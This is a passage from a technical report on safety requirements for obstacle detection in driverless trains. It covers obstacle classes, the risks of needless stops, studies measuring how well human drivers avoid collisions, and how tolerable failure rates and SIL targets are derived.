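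| 2.1 Movable, in the profile, dangerous only to those struck | People, small animals, light vehicles | Sound the horn and flash the lights, perhaps slow down; stop if a person cannot get clear | Deaths outside the train |
| 2.2 Movable, in the profile, dangerous to the train | Large animals, heavy vehicles | Warn and slow down; stop if the obstacle cannot get clear | Serious, on and off the train |
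| 3 Fixed, beside the profile | Damaged overhead line, unstable slope | Tell the control centre and follow its orders | Indirect, but possibly serious |
| 4.1 Movable, beside the profile, at risk only themselves | People, small animals, light vehicles | Warn; slow down or stop if they keep moving towards the track | Deaths outside the train |
| 4.2 Movable, beside the profile, dangerous to the train | Large animals, road vehicles | As for 4.1, with emergency braking possible for heavy vehicles | Serious, on and off the train |

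The detector has to find rare obstacles such as landslips, which could cause the worst single accident, but most of the lives at stake are those of people on foot and in cars. Rosić and colleagues report that collisions made up only about 0.6% of accidents on European railways in 2019. Moving trains kill over 600 people a year, not counting suicides, and another 250 to 300 die at level crossings.

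Some classes of object are hard for a sensor to tell apart. Whether a cardboard box is dangerous depends on its size, position and contents, and a camera cannot show whether it is empty. The danger also depends on the train, since an object that a heavy freight locomotive pushes aside may endanger a light diesel railcar.

People are harder still, because the right response depends on who is on the track. According to Rosić and colleagues, a driver who sees a railway worker on the track, even at very short range, will only sound the horn, because the worker is trained to step clear in time. For a small child, the driver starts braking from far away. A detector could learn to treat anyone in a reflective vest as a worker, which would be dangerous near a school whose pupils wear such vests on outings.

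Predicting movement can matter more than measuring distance. A car just leaving a level crossing is usually a small risk, while a car approaching the crossing fast from some way off is a large one. Drivers of rail vehicles sometimes even use a pedestrian's body language to judge what the person will do. The detector has to keep tracking people and vehicles beside the track, because one step can move a person from class 4.1 to class 2.1.

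The intended use also changes which hazards matter most. *Safety concepts to enable autonomous train operations in semi-restricted industrial areas* (Tiusanen and Öörni, 2023) describes an analysis by the Finnish research centre VTT of AutoCar, a planned battery-powered freight train that would move one to four wagons around industrial sites at up to 20 km/h. The VTT team rated running over a person as a high risk, hitting a road vehicle as medium and hitting a heavy object on the rails as low. On a passenger line, a heavy object belongs to the class with catastrophic consequences, but hitting one at 20 km/h with no passengers aboard can do much less harm. Three specialists rated the risks by judgement at the concept stage rather than calculating them from accident data, and the study excludes the public main line.

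### Why not simply stop for everything?

Railways have traditionally assumed the worst when in doubt. Rosić and colleagues argue that this principle fails for obstacle detection, for three reasons. Emergency braking can itself derail a train. Most detected objects don't require a stop, so stopping for all of them would bring traffic to a standstill. And with no staff aboard, the procedures after each stop take far longer.

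The argument about traffic is strong. In 2019, Denmark's national safety authority recorded over 1,200 risky events with people or at level crossings, but only 199 serious and minor accidents involving obstacles. Most encounters end without harm even though the train does not stop, and these figures do not include harmless packaging and branches. The derailment argument is narrower. It rests on an assessment of freight derailments by the consultancy Det Norske Veritas, and it is most plausible for long freight trains, because wagons at the rear can push against those in front. It applies less to short passenger trains.

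Rosić and colleagues conclude that a detector must classify obstacles at least as well as a driver. But classification introduces the risk of mistaking a dangerous object for a harmless one. The detector in the Munich simulation only had to establish that something was in the way, so it could not mistake a steel beam for packaging, but it would also stop for packaging. As a compromise, the train can slow down whenever the class is uncertain so that the detector can look again from closer up. This delays the train at every doubtful object, but far less than a full stop would.

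A needless stop can be dangerous in a place like a tunnel, where passengers may have to walk out in the dark. If the train is on fire, they also need to know which way the smoke is moving. According to Europe's Rail, an evacuation without staff would require someone to stop trains in the opposite direction, make sure the overhead wire is dead and tell passengers which way to go. It therefore proposes that a train with a fire on board should continue to a station or rescue point before it stops. If the detector mistook a reflection on the tunnel wall for an obstacle and ordered an emergency stop, the train would stop in the tunnel instead.

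Passengers may also let themselves out. European rules require each door to have an emergency opening device that works below 10 km/h. If a train stands on an open line for half an hour with no staff aboard to explain why, some passengers may climb down onto the track, where the next train's detector will have to detect them.

Tiusanen and Öörni point out that road users who see an automatic train give way at a level crossing may learn to expect it, and may then cross in front of a train that is too close to stop. Finnish law obliges road users to give way, but this rule works only if they believe that trains will not stop for them. Hard braking can also wear a flat spot into a wheel.

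A train should still react to a car stuck on a crossing, but the railway should try to keep road users off the crossing in the first place. Tiusanen and Öörni recommend barriers with lights and a bell, and low speeds where traffic is heavy. In one version of their concept, the yard's control system automatically starts the crossing's alarm and holds the train back if it would otherwise reach the crossing within 20 seconds. At 20 km/h, this applies to any train that starts less than about 110 metres away.

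### How can the detector fail when nothing is broken?

The VTT worksheet for running over a person lists causes including control system failure, communication system failure and carelessness by the person on the track. It also has a separate entry, "does not notice the person". This cause needs its own entry because it can occur while every component works.

When equipment breaks, the system can often recognise the fault and stop the train. The Dutch train did this, and Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) reports that the system then prevented further movement until conditions had recovered. The VTT team also requires AutoCar to stop the train if the safety, control or communication system fails.

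A functional insufficiency is a limit of the design that causes unsafe behaviour even though nothing has broken. In the Munich simulation, for example, the lidar program missed the wagon-sized cubes because of its default settings. The simulated sensor delivered its points and the program ran as written, so a rule that stops the train after a fault would not have been triggered.

Routine checks have the same limitation. The Europe's Rail analysis assumes a daily test of the horn, which is a sensible way to find a broken horn. But a camera can pass a daily test and still produce pictures in which the network fails to detect a child at dusk. Some problems, such as a dirty lens, fall between these two kinds of failure. The lens isn't broken, but software can look for the blurred patch that the dirt leaves in every picture and treat it as a fault.

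The task itself may also limit what detection can achieve. Tiusanen and Öörni require AutoCar to detect a person from far enough away to stop "under all circumstances", but they also describe people who come unexpectedly from behind a building or a vehicle. With the braking values from the curve calculation, a train at 20 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop. If someone steps out 10 metres ahead, the train reaches them at about 18 km/h even if it detects them immediately. No detector can meet the requirement in this case, so the site has to keep people away from such corners, for example with a railing.

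### Which safeguards still work without a driver?

An existing safeguard counts in the assessment only if it works on the train being assessed. Europe's Rail examined this question for three onboard modules of a GoA3 or GoA4 train, with engineers from several national railways and from manufacturers such as Siemens, Alstom and Hitachi. The automatic driving module controls traction and brakes. The automatic processing module responds to incidents in place of the driver and attendant. The repository exchanges data with the trackside.

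The analysis, revised in December 2025, excludes perception, which includes obstacle detection, as well as remote driving and sabotage. A companion analysis in work package 8.2 of the same project was to cover perception. The project was due to run until 31 May 2026, according to Europe's Rail's *TE06 Enabler 6*, but the partnership does not appear to have published that analysis. This is a serious gap because the Europe's Rail analysts warn that one cannot easily separate detecting an obstacle from reacting to it. Europe's Rail's *Documentation of use cases for Perception system* (2025), which deals with unplanned obstacles, provides some of the groundwork.

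For the three modules, the analysts worked from the bottom up. They applied the keywords to each output of each function and classified the possible accident by severity. The severity determined an initial limit on how often the function may fail, which they relaxed wherever an independent safeguard would prevent the accident or make it less severe.

This method covers the listed functions thoroughly, but it can miss hazards that arise from how people use the railway, because these may not belong to any function. The analysts say their method needs a complementary top-down analysis, which starts from the operation of the whole railway.

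Many of the identified safeguards were designed for trains with drivers, but some work just as well without a driver. The interlock that cuts traction while a door is open does not depend on anyone in the cab, and neither does train protection when it stops a train from going too fast.

The passenger alarm depends on the driver. On a conventional train, the alarm sounds in the cab, and the train brakes if the driver does not acknowledge it within ten seconds. The driver can override the braking, for example to get out of a tunnel. On an unattended train, the alarm might go to a control centre instead, but the connection may not work everywhere on the line. If nobody answers and the train brakes automatically, it may stop in a tunnel with a fire on board. The analysts left this open and asked whether the European rules could change.

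In the entry for the horn, the analysts note that if the processing module fails to sound it, the train can still avoid a collision by braking promptly when the perception system detects an obstacle. The safety of the horn function therefore relies partly on a detector that the study does not assess. The horn and the braking may not be independent safeguards either, because the processing module also decides how the train responds to the perception system's output. A fault in that module could silence the horn and prevent the braking at the same time.

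The most important unresolved result is that the analysts could not confirm that the driving module needs only Basic Integrity, the least demanding class, below SIL 1. Its designers had assumed this level would be enough, which would let the same module work in trains that still have a driver. For the function that regulates traction and braking, the analysts calculated that at most one dangerous failure in ten million hours is tolerable. Basic Integrity covers only functions that may fail at least a hundred times as often, that is, once in 100,000 hours or more frequently.

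This directly affects obstacle detection because the driving equipment on a train like the Dutch one normally carries out the stop that the detector requests. Train protection intervenes if that equipment fails to stop at a red signal, but not if it fails to brake for a fallen tree. The analysts suggest documenting safeguards that designers may have overlooked, adding new ones, or having the processing module supervise the driving module's dangerous outputs.

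They also report an organisational failure. An earlier project had identified some of these hazards in a previous version of the design. Its safety experts gave the designers the list but had little further contact with them, so the designers resolved only some of the hazards, and others remained in the version that Europe's Rail analysed. Someone therefore needs to be responsible for resolving each hazard on the list.

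### One hazard in a depot and on a rural line

The danger of failing to detect a person varies greatly from place to place. In a fenced depot, a cleaner might be walking between parked trains as an unattended train approaches at 20 km/h, a speed from which it needs about 28 metres to stop. According to Europe's Rail, the detector on the Dutch train found people at about 50 to 70 metres in daylight during standing tests in a shunting yard. That leaves a comfortable margin if the cleaner is in view.

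If the detector misses a cleaner in the depot, several safeguards that don't depend on it remain. The depot fence keeps strangers out, marked walkways keep staff off most of the tracks, and the train can give a warning signal whenever it moves, as the VTT team requires of AutoCar. The hardest case is a cleaner who steps out from between two parked trains just ahead of the moving one. A better detector would not help much, but the depot can forbid people to enter the neighbouring tracks while the train is moving.

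On a rural line, the person might be a cyclist at dusk on a crossing without barriers, with a passenger train approaching at 80 km/h. The train needs about 375 metres to stop. Even if the Dutch detector kept its daylight range of 70 metres at dusk, the train would reach the cyclist about three seconds after detection, before the brakes had slowed it much. A detector for this line needs several times that range, and trees beside the track may still block its view.

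There are also fewer safeguards if the detector misses the cyclist. The cyclist has a duty to give way, but may not hear or see the train. Barriers would work even if the detector failed, but only at the crossing, so they would not protect a farm worker who takes a short cut across the line. If the train sounds its horn only when the detector reports someone, a missed cyclist gets no warning. The railway can avoid this by having the train use its position on the map to sound the horn before every such crossing.

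## How well do human drivers avoid obstacles, and can they serve as the yardstick?

A human driver would sometimes fail to see the cyclist at dusk too, and railways accept this risk today. Many proposals for a safety target therefore require a detector to be at least as good as the driver it replaces. Railway engineers call this GAME, from the French *globalement au moins équivalent* ("overall at least equivalent"). Rosić and colleagues derive it from EU safety law, whose basic aim is to preserve the existing level of safety. They see no strong argument for requiring more for approval.

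The driver then becomes the reference system, an existing system, accepted as safe, with which engineers compare the new one. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) argues that European rules permit this, because a reference system needs only to have similar functions and interfaces to the new system. Tagiew and Balaji consider a colour camera similar enough to the human eye for a fairly simple comparison. If the equipment senses the line differently, as a lidar arguably does, the proposer also needs another reference system or another method of proof.

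Nobody knows how well drivers avoid obstacles, because railways record collisions but seldom record encounters that ended well. If a region's trains hit 100 obstacles last year, the drivers may have avoided ten others or ten thousand. Rosić and colleagues add that accident statistics count some good reactions as failures. A driver who brakes at once and hits a car at 40 km/h instead of 100 is still recorded only as having had a collision.

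### Estimating the avoided collisions from the recorded ones

*Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024) tries to estimate from collisions alone how many obstacles drivers avoid. The method assumes that a driver who cannot see an obstacle cannot avoid it. Collisions in poor visibility should therefore show how many obstacles there are, and if there are fewer collisions in good visibility, the difference should be the number that drivers avoided.

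A European railway operator supplied a list of 921 accidents on one region's network from January 2022 to January 2024. Excluding 310 with a missing or impossible line number or location left 611. Each was classified by its time and place as happening by day or night and on straight or curved track. Only daylight on straight track counted as good visibility.

The estimate rests on three assumptions:

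1. Obstacles are equally frequent in good and poor visibility.
2. A collision happens only when an obstacle requires a stop and the driver reacts too late.
3. At night and in curves, the driver never reacts in time.

Let V stand for good visibility, nV for poor visibility, A for an accident and R for a reaction early enough to stop before the obstacle. The share of obstacles for which drivers stop in time in good visibility is then

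P(R|V) = 1 − [P(V|A)/P(V)] / [P(nV|A)/P(nV)].

P(V|A) is the share of accidents that happened in good visibility, and P(V) is the share of all train running that took place in good visibility. Their ratio shows whether good visibility has more or fewer accidents than its share of the traffic would suggest. The second bracket makes the same comparison for poor visibility.

The researchers estimated that 41.55% of train running took place in good visibility and 58.45% in poor visibility, while the corresponding shares of accidents were 33.72% and 66.28%. Relative to the amount of running, the accident rate was therefore about 0.81 in good visibility (33.72/41.55) and 1.13 in poor visibility (66.28/58.45), a ratio of 0.716. The researchers assume that drivers avoid no collisions in poor visibility, so this ratio implies that they avoided 28.4% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence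 interval 15.7% to 39.8%). Multiplying 28.4% by the 41.55% of running in good visibility gives about 12% overall.

Four of the six authors work for Futurail, a Munich autonomous-train company, and a low figure for human drivers sets a low bar for such a company's products. The arithmetic is correct and the authors discuss many of the weaknesses, but someone without a commercial interest in the result should repeat the study with other data.

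### What if the assumptions are wrong?

The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in 611 accidents, not for errors in the assumptions, which could matter more. As a rough check based on the study's own figures, the last column of the table shows each condition's share of accidents divided by its share of train running.

| Condition | Share of train running | Share of accidents | Ratio |
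|---|---|---|---|
| Day, straight track | 41.55% | 33.72% | 0.81 |
| Day, curve | 26.82% | 28.64% | 1.07 |
| Night, straight track | 19.22% | 22.09% | 1.15 |
| Night, curve | 12.41% | 15.55% | 1.25 |

If the assumptions were exactly right, the ratios for the three poor-visibility conditions would differ only by chance. They range from 1.07 to 1.25, and with so few accidents, chance could well explain that spread. The data are therefore consistent with the assumptions, but they are too sparse to rule out a moderate error.

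It is doubtful that obstacles are equally common in good and poor visibility, because the most frequent accidents in the database involved wild animals, people on the track and trees. Deer often move about at dusk and at night, while walkers are more likely to be out by day. The result is sensitive to such differences. If obstacles were 40% more frequent in poor visibility, the formula would imply that drivers avoided no collisions. If they were 30% less frequent, it would imply that drivers avoided half of the collisions in good visibility.

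Under the second assumption, the formula counts it as a success for the driver when a person sees the train from far away, by day on straight track, and walks off before the driver does anything. The accident list may cause an error in the other direction. It has categories for stones thrown at trains and rocks that fall onto a moving train, and no driver can stop for these. The researchers removed only records with unusable locations, so such events may remain in the sample and make the drivers look less effective.

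The third assumption is the weakest, especially for curves. The researchers set the threshold for a curve at a radius of 10 kilometres after looking at how different values sorted the track. A curve of that radius is almost straight. With 5 metres of side clearance, a driver can see about 630 metres along it, while the example train needs only 375 metres to stop from 80 km/h. The threshold would suit a train at 130 km/h, which needs about 650 metres by Tagiew's simpler calculation, but many regional trains run more slowly. On an open plain, even a tight curve blocks very little of the view, as Lahneche and colleagues acknowledge.

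The paper assumes that headlights show an obstacle at night from no more than 100 to 150 metres. The example train can stop within 150 metres from just under 50 km/h, so drivers on slow lines should be able to avoid some collisions in the dark. If drivers avoid one in five collisions in poor visibility, the formula gives an avoidance rate of 43% in good visibility instead of 28%, and 29% overall instead of 12%.

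The traffic figures add further uncertainty. The share of night running comes from national data that include high-speed trains, but the accident list covers no high-speed lines. The researchers also weighted curves by the length of each line, not by how many trains use it. The 12% is therefore a rough estimate of how often drivers in one region stop before an obstacle, and it is far too uncertain to use in a requirement.

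### Why do near misses give such a different picture?

Rosić and colleagues asked 68 Serbian train drivers, with an average of 21.7 years in the job, how many collisions and near misses they had experienced. The last column of the table is calculated from their answers.

| Encounter with | Collisions | Near misses | Share avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another train | 7 | 6 | 46% |
| Object dangerous to the train | 27 | 54 | 67% |
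| Road users at a level crossing | 69 | 217 | 76% |
| Person | 53 | 255 | 83% |
| Large animal | 18 | 37 | 67% |

The drivers avoided a collision in about 77% of all these events, even though the collisions with people include suicides. The true share may be higher, because people remember a fatal accident for life but forget someone who stepped aside in time. The drivers reported 255 near misses with people, fewer than four each over an average of more than two decades. Most drivers gave exact numbers only for collisions with rail vehicles, landslides and people, and estimated the rest.

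For this reason, Rosić and colleagues took their frequencies mainly from the Danish records for 2019, which list 199 accidents and more than 1,200 risky events that did not end in an accident. They conclude that collisions were avoided in over 93% of events with moving obstacles. The Danish count of risky events is also uncertain. It rose by about 200 in a year, which could mean more danger or just more diligent reporting.

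The 93% and 12% figures can both be right because they describe different events. Lahneche and colleagues try to count obstacles that require a stop, and they credit the driver with stopping in time. Rosić and colleagues count situations in which a train could have hit someone. They treat a collision as avoided even if the train never slowed down, including when the person left the track after a warning, which happens often.

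An invented example shows how both figures can be true of the same railway. Suppose trains meet 1,000 people on the track. Of these, 920 get clear by themselves or after hearing the horn, and 80 do not. Drivers stop in time for 10 of the 80 and hit the other 70. In total, 93% of the encounters end without a collision, although drivers stop in time for only about 12% of the people who do not get clear.

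Neither study shows how many of the 920 got clear because of the horn, which is what matters most when a railway removes the driver. If all 920 would have noticed the train anyway, the driver prevented 10 collisions. If half of them needed the horn, the driver prevented 470, and a detector that matched the driver's braking but never sounded the horn would lead to 530 collisions instead of 70. The 12% is therefore a poor yardstick for the driver's whole job, even if it is accurate for braking. Forward-facing cameras on today's trains could record how often people move only after the horn sounds.

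### How far ahead do drivers see an obstacle?

Researchers can also directly measure how far away drivers notice objects on the track. Tagiew and Balaji compiled the published distances, and the table lists some of them.

| Object | Source of the data | Distance at detection |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day | German field experiments | 400 m (median) |
| Passenger car, by day | German field experiments | 300 m (median) |
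| Person without a safety jacket, by day | German field experiments | 240 m (median) |
| Person or car, at night | German field experiments | Under 60 m (median) |
| Adult-sized target, good visibility | Russian field experiments | 323 m (mean), range 147–600 m |
| Child-sized target, good visibility | Russian field experiments | 186 m (mean), range 106–320 m |
| Fallen tree | Japanese accident records | 60 m (median), range 50–130 m |
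| Fallen rock | Japanese accident records | 30 m (median), range 7–100 m |

These distances are consistent with drivers warning people more often than stopping for them. If the driver of the example train notices a person at 240 metres, the train still reaches that spot at about 50 km/h, but the person has around 13 seconds to get clear. At 60 metres, the person has less than three seconds. A current detector can fall far short of the longer distances by day. The one on the Dutch train found people at about 50 to 70 metres.

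The Japanese figures are much lower, partly because they come from accident records, which leave out drivers who saw a tree early and stopped. Figures from field experiments may be too high, since drivers who take part tend to expect an obstacle.

The largest public set of measurements comes from two simulators in Germany. It contains 711 reactions by 43 qualified drivers, who had to sound the horn as soon as they saw an orange or brown cube. The cubes were 90 or 180 centimetres across and appeared about 800 metres ahead, on straight track, at speeds of 40, 100 or 160 km/h. Tagiew and Balaji present these data as a basis for performance targets, but they also report that the published data omit how often drivers failed to react. This is a serious gap because a safety target has to cover the cubes drivers overlook as well as how quickly they respond to the ones they notice.

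The drivers also met up to eight cubes in about half an hour, far more than on a real line, and knew they would not hit any. The same cube looked nearly twice as large in one simulator as in the other, so pooling the results would be misleading.

Drivers' reaction times also vary from one journey to the next. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) reports mean reaction times of 4.5 seconds in one simulated drive and 3.7 in another. At 80 km/h, a train covers about 18 metres in the extra 0.8 seconds. In a real cab, the two means were 11.7 and 3.5 seconds, but this gap is weak evidence at most because there were only three drivers.

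### Putting horn and brake on one scale

Comparing drivers with detectors requires a measure that applies to both. Railways often express human reliability as an error probability, the share of tasks a person gets wrong. Tagiew argues that a simple miss rate does not suit obstacle detection, because a train may detect an obstacle at 600 metres, at 60 metres or only on impact. He proposes measuring the distance at which a detector has found a given percentage of obstacles, and plotting it against false alarms per hour. Because developers can adjust the sensitivity, each detector has a curve instead of a single score.

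The horn and the brake can have different minimum values on this scale. For false emergency braking, Tagiew adopts a limit of one in 10,000 hours from KOMPAS, an earlier German project. For false horn signals, he suggests one in 100 hours, since a needless horn delays nobody, although people who live near the line may object. The required distances also differ, because a horn helps someone in a car only within about 350 metres, while early braking is useful up to the train's stopping distance. One detector may therefore be better for the horn and another for the brake.

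Tagiew and Klotz (2024), in *Performance Metric for Horn and Brake Automation on Mainline Trains*, presented the idea at a conference and asked practitioners for data. Drivers cannot yet be placed on the chart because Tagiew lists distances for them without false alarm rates. The result also depends on the percentage chosen. A detector that finds 95% of people by 400 metres and never finds the rest looks excellent at 95% but fails at 99%. Tagiew also calls avoiding false stops the primary goal and timely detection the secondary one. This may make sense for a programmer, because nearly all the pictures show an empty track. In a safety case, the order must be reversed, because a railway may not accept missing people in order to run on time.

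Work on a common method has since led to DIN SPEC 91516 (DIN, 2025), which describes how to measure a train driver's performance. DIN published the 45-page document in July 2025, lists it as current and offers it free of charge. According to its table of contents, it covers failure probabilities, reaction times, distances and the rate of avoided accidents, as well as four ways to measure them: theoretical analysis of human reliability, simulators, field experiments and accident statistics.

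The document is a guide for developers and does not set the performance values that a driverless train must reach for authorisation. It was written under a fast procedure that does not require all interested parties to take part. The business plan from DIN (2024) names Tagiew as the initiator and rules out a public draft for comment. The consortium members it lists include Siemens Mobility, the testing company TÜV Rheinland, several research institutes and Alex Haag of Futurail, a co-author of the accident study, but no train operator or drivers' union. A manufacturer can use the document to measure a driver in an agreed way, but still has to justify the target to the assessor and the authority.

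### Is an average driver good enough?

If drivers really stop in time for only 12% of obstacles, a detector that did the same would satisfy the principle of equal safety. But an operator could hardly defend using that detector after a fatal accident if better equipment was available. Lahneche and colleagues reply that nobody should expect a machine to avoid every collision when drivers cannot. They are right about encounters where the train cannot brake in time or a hillside hides the obstacle until it is too late. But those encounters should be left out of the comparison, which should measure how often the detector reacts in time when a timely reaction was possible.

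The average also mixes alert drivers with tired ones, and daylight with darkness. An alert driver sees a person at 240 metres by day, which is a demanding standard. At night the driver's range is under 60 metres, so matching it would achieve little, and a thermal camera or lidar may well do better. A proposer should therefore set a separate target for each condition, based on an alert driver rather than an average one.

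A detector that is safer than a driver overall can also shift risk from one group to another. It might detect more fallen trees than a driver but fewer children, making passengers safer and people on the track less safe. Slides from safe.trAIn list protecting passengers from heavy obstacles and protecting people on the track as separate objectives. A comparison with the driver should also assess them separately.

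Even with equal numbers for each group, an AI system may make different kinds of errors from a driver. Drivers mostly overlook people who are far away, half hidden or hard to see against the background, while a neural network can also miss someone in plain view. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed participants railway pictures in which a simulated AI had failed to mark some people, some of them hard to see and others obvious. The plausibility of the misses influenced how participants rated the AI, but the missed people's position relative to the track mattered most, although participants knew that the AI could not judge this. The participants came from a university's volunteer pool, so the result may not hold for professional assessors.

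Implausible misses also matter because a whole fleet may repeat them. When one driver overlooks a person, the next may well see them, but trains running the same network may all overlook the same kind of person in the same situation. The detector could therefore match human drivers on average and still fail every time at a particular spot on the line.

Detection distance also doesn't capture how drivers interpret what they see. Müller and Schmidt (2024), in *Beyond object identification*, showed 33 train drivers pictures of possible obstacles and asked them to explain how dangerous each situation was. For objects, the drivers mostly talked about visible features such as position and size. For people, they also inferred intentions and states of mind. A hood might mean that a person could not hear or see the train, and a hood in bright sunshine made some drivers think of suicide. The drivers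 rated the picture with the most people, a busy suburban platform, as the least dangerous.

The interviews used still pictures, and Müller and Schmidt do not claim that drivers use all these cues at speed or that using them prevents collisions. But the interviews do show drivers inferring what might happen next, which a test with cubes on straight track cannot measure. When shown a picture of an abandoned pram, several drivers expected the mother to come running after it. A detector that reported the pram from 400 metres and classified it as a light object would have an excellent detection distance, but it would not have predicted that someone might follow the pram.

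## What failure rate may the detector have?

EU Regulation 402/2013 gives a proposer three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: comparing the detector with a driver, following a code of practice, or estimating the risk explicitly. The proposer may choose a different one for each hazard. For obstacle detection, these methods have led to targets from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A function that only just meets SIL 1 may fail a thousand times as often as one that only just meets SIL 4.

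### Which principle fits obstacle detection?

A code of practice is a set of rules that the railway sector widely recognises. A proposer who follows the rules for a hazard does not have to analyse that hazard further. Proposers can take this approach for the trackside equipment that checks whether a level crossing is clear, which does a similar job to the onboard detector, because Germany already has rules for it. Kinas and colleagues (2023), in *SRSS 2023 Tagungsband*, describe how ATO-RISK, a German research project on acceptable risk for automated main-line trains, used codes of practice.

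The existing rules offer little support for a learned detector. The railway software standard EN 50716 advises against machine learning for any function above Basic Integrity, as Röhrig (2025) points out in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, TÜV Rheinland's final report on its part in safe.trAIn. Thomas and Conrad think selected railway rules could still help alongside an explicit risk estimate.

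The driver can serve as a reference system only if someone can quantify the driver's performance, and the unit matters. Thomas and Conrad criticise the simple assumption that a driver makes one error in 1,000 hours, which they say would lead to comparatively high targets. For example, if a driver is inattentive for one hour in every thousand and a dangerous obstacle appears once in 10,000 hours, the two coincide only once in ten million hours. A detector held to that standard would have to be far better than the real drivers in the accident studies.

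The permitted failure rate therefore has to come mainly from explicit risk estimation. The proposer estimates how often a hazard arises, what usually prevents an accident and how bad an accident would be, and then calculates how often the detector may fail.

### Failures per hour and failures per obstacle

Railway standards define safety integrity levels by dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, also has a scale for functions that are seldom needed, based on the probability of failure on demand. For a detector, this is the share of encounters requiring a response in which it doesn't trigger one in time.

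| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.001% to 0.01% |

Nobody can convert one scale into the other without knowing how often obstacles occur. A detector that would overlook a person does no harm as long as the track is empty. The rate of hazardous events is therefore

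obstacles requiring a response per hour × probability of failure on demand.

Suppose that once every 10,000 operating hours a train meets an obstacle it must stop for, and that the detector fails in 1% of these encounters. Hazardous events then occur at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour. If obstacles are ten times as frequent, the rate with the same detector is 10⁻⁵ per hour.

For a fleet of 100 trains, each in service for 5,000 hours a year, a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour means one missed obstacle every two years, and a rate of 10⁻⁵ means five a year.

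The two scales agree at one demand in 10,000 hours, which is a little over a year of continuous running. IEC 61508 therefore allows the on-demand scale only for functions needed no more than once a year, and requires the hourly scale for functions needed more often.

### How the line changes the target

The table shows how many obstacles a detector may miss in four places if the limit is 10⁻⁶ hazardous events per hour. The obstacle frequencies are invented, but the differences between the places are plausible.

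| Place | One obstacle requiring a stop every | Hazardous events per hour at 1% failure | Highest failure share for 10⁻⁶ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line fenced throughout, no level crossings | 100,000 hours | 10⁻⁷ | 10% |
| Rural line, few crossings | 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁶ | 1% |
| Suburban line with footpaths and busy crossings | 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1% |
| Tram in a shopping street | 100 hours | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01% |

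A fence that keeps out nine people in ten therefore lowers this risk as much as reducing the detector's miss rate to a tenth. The fence may well be cheaper, and its effect is easier to prove. But it doesn't stop falling trees or rocks, so a line through old forest or a cutting with loose rock can have a high demand rate even if nobody ever walks there.

An average for the whole line can also hide a dangerous stretch. Suppose half of all obstacles on a 50-kilometre line appear along 500 metres beside a school. At constant speed, a train spends 1% of its time there, so it meets obstacles on that stretch at 50 times the average rate. If the average is one obstacle per 10,000 hours, the train would meet one for every 200 hours it spent on the stretch. The proposer can fence the 500 metres or slow the train down there without improving the detector.

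As in the comparison with drivers, the detector's failure share should exclude obstacles that the terrain hides until the train can no longer stop in time. Collisions with those obstacles still happen, so they have to be counted separately in the risk estimate.

The real frequency is hard to establish. The 68 Serbian drivers surveyed by Rosić and colleagues recalled 743 collisions and near misses over careers totalling nearly 1,500 years, or about one per driver every two years. Assuming a driver spends 1,000 hours a year at the controls, that is one event in 2,000 hours. Events with other trains or with objects dangerous to the train occurred about once in 16,000 hours, and events with people about once in 5,000. Many of the people got clear without the train stopping, so the figure overstates how often braking is needed. It may understate how often the horn is needed, because drivers forget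 uneventful encounters.

### How ATO-RISK sets a target without good data

Germany does not have enough accident data to estimate all these quantities reliably. Jens Braband of Siemens Mobility therefore proposed a semi-quantitative method for ATO-RISK in 2021, in which analysts choose between defined classes instead of estimating every probability. It has six steps:

1. Define the function, such as protection against obstacles on the track, and the situations in which the train uses it.
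2. Identify how the function can fail and what could follow.
3. Choose an acceptance principle, which for GoA3 and GoA4 will usually be explicit risk estimation.
4. Assign the possible accident to a severity category.
5. Use fixed tables to credit barriers, meaning safeguards that make the accident less likely or less severe.
6. Read the tolerable hazard rate from a risk score matrix, which combines the severity with the barriers.

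The severity categories describe typical accidents, and their developers checked them against Deutsche Bahn's accident database. The developers chose serious but credible outcomes rather than average ones. The analysis distinguishes low, medium and high speeds, and speeds above 160 km/h need a separate argument. Few barriers remain at GoA4, and none should depend on a person's actions.

The resulting target has a limited scope because the category for hitting an obstacle is based on objects that take up only part of the clearance profile, such as a tree or a forgotten brake shoe. It does not cover a wagon that the signalling has failed to detect, or an object deliberately placed on the track. The project also left out shunting, so its targets do not automatically apply to a driverless train in a yard.

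One clear advantage of the method is that it sets the same target hazard rate whether engineers build the function from relays or from a neural network. A developer therefore cannot argue for a less strict target on the grounds that neural networks are hard to verify.

According to Thomas and Conrad, Braband and colleagues used explicit risk estimation in 2023 to set detailed targets for selected automated driving functions. These ranged from SIL 1 to SIL 3, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases. This spread is expected, because failing to stop for a landslip at 160 km/h and failing to warn a track worker at 30 km/h have very different consequences. One detector serves several functions, which can have different targets, so the phrase "the SIL of obstacle detection" is misleading.

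Röhrig reports that safe.trAIn could not fully apply ATO-RISK's analysis of obstacle detection. The risk score matrix appears only in a German preliminary standard and has gained little importance in European standardisation. He also finds its barriers, especially the credit for periodic tests, hard to apply to machine learning.

A short calculation supports his point about the tests. If a camera fails unnoticed once in 100,000 hours and staff test it every 24 hours, a fault lasts 12 hours on average before they find it, so the camera is out of action about 0.012% of the time, far below 1%. More frequent tests would therefore help very little, because most of a learned detector's failures are likely to occur while the equipment is working.

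### Why did safe.trAIn choose 1%?

Meller and colleagues justify using a probability of failure on demand on the grounds that dangerous obstacles are rare. Analyses had shown that a regional train meets fewer than one a year. The project's safety experts then used event trees to derive a limit of 1%, which Meller and colleagues equate with SIL 2.

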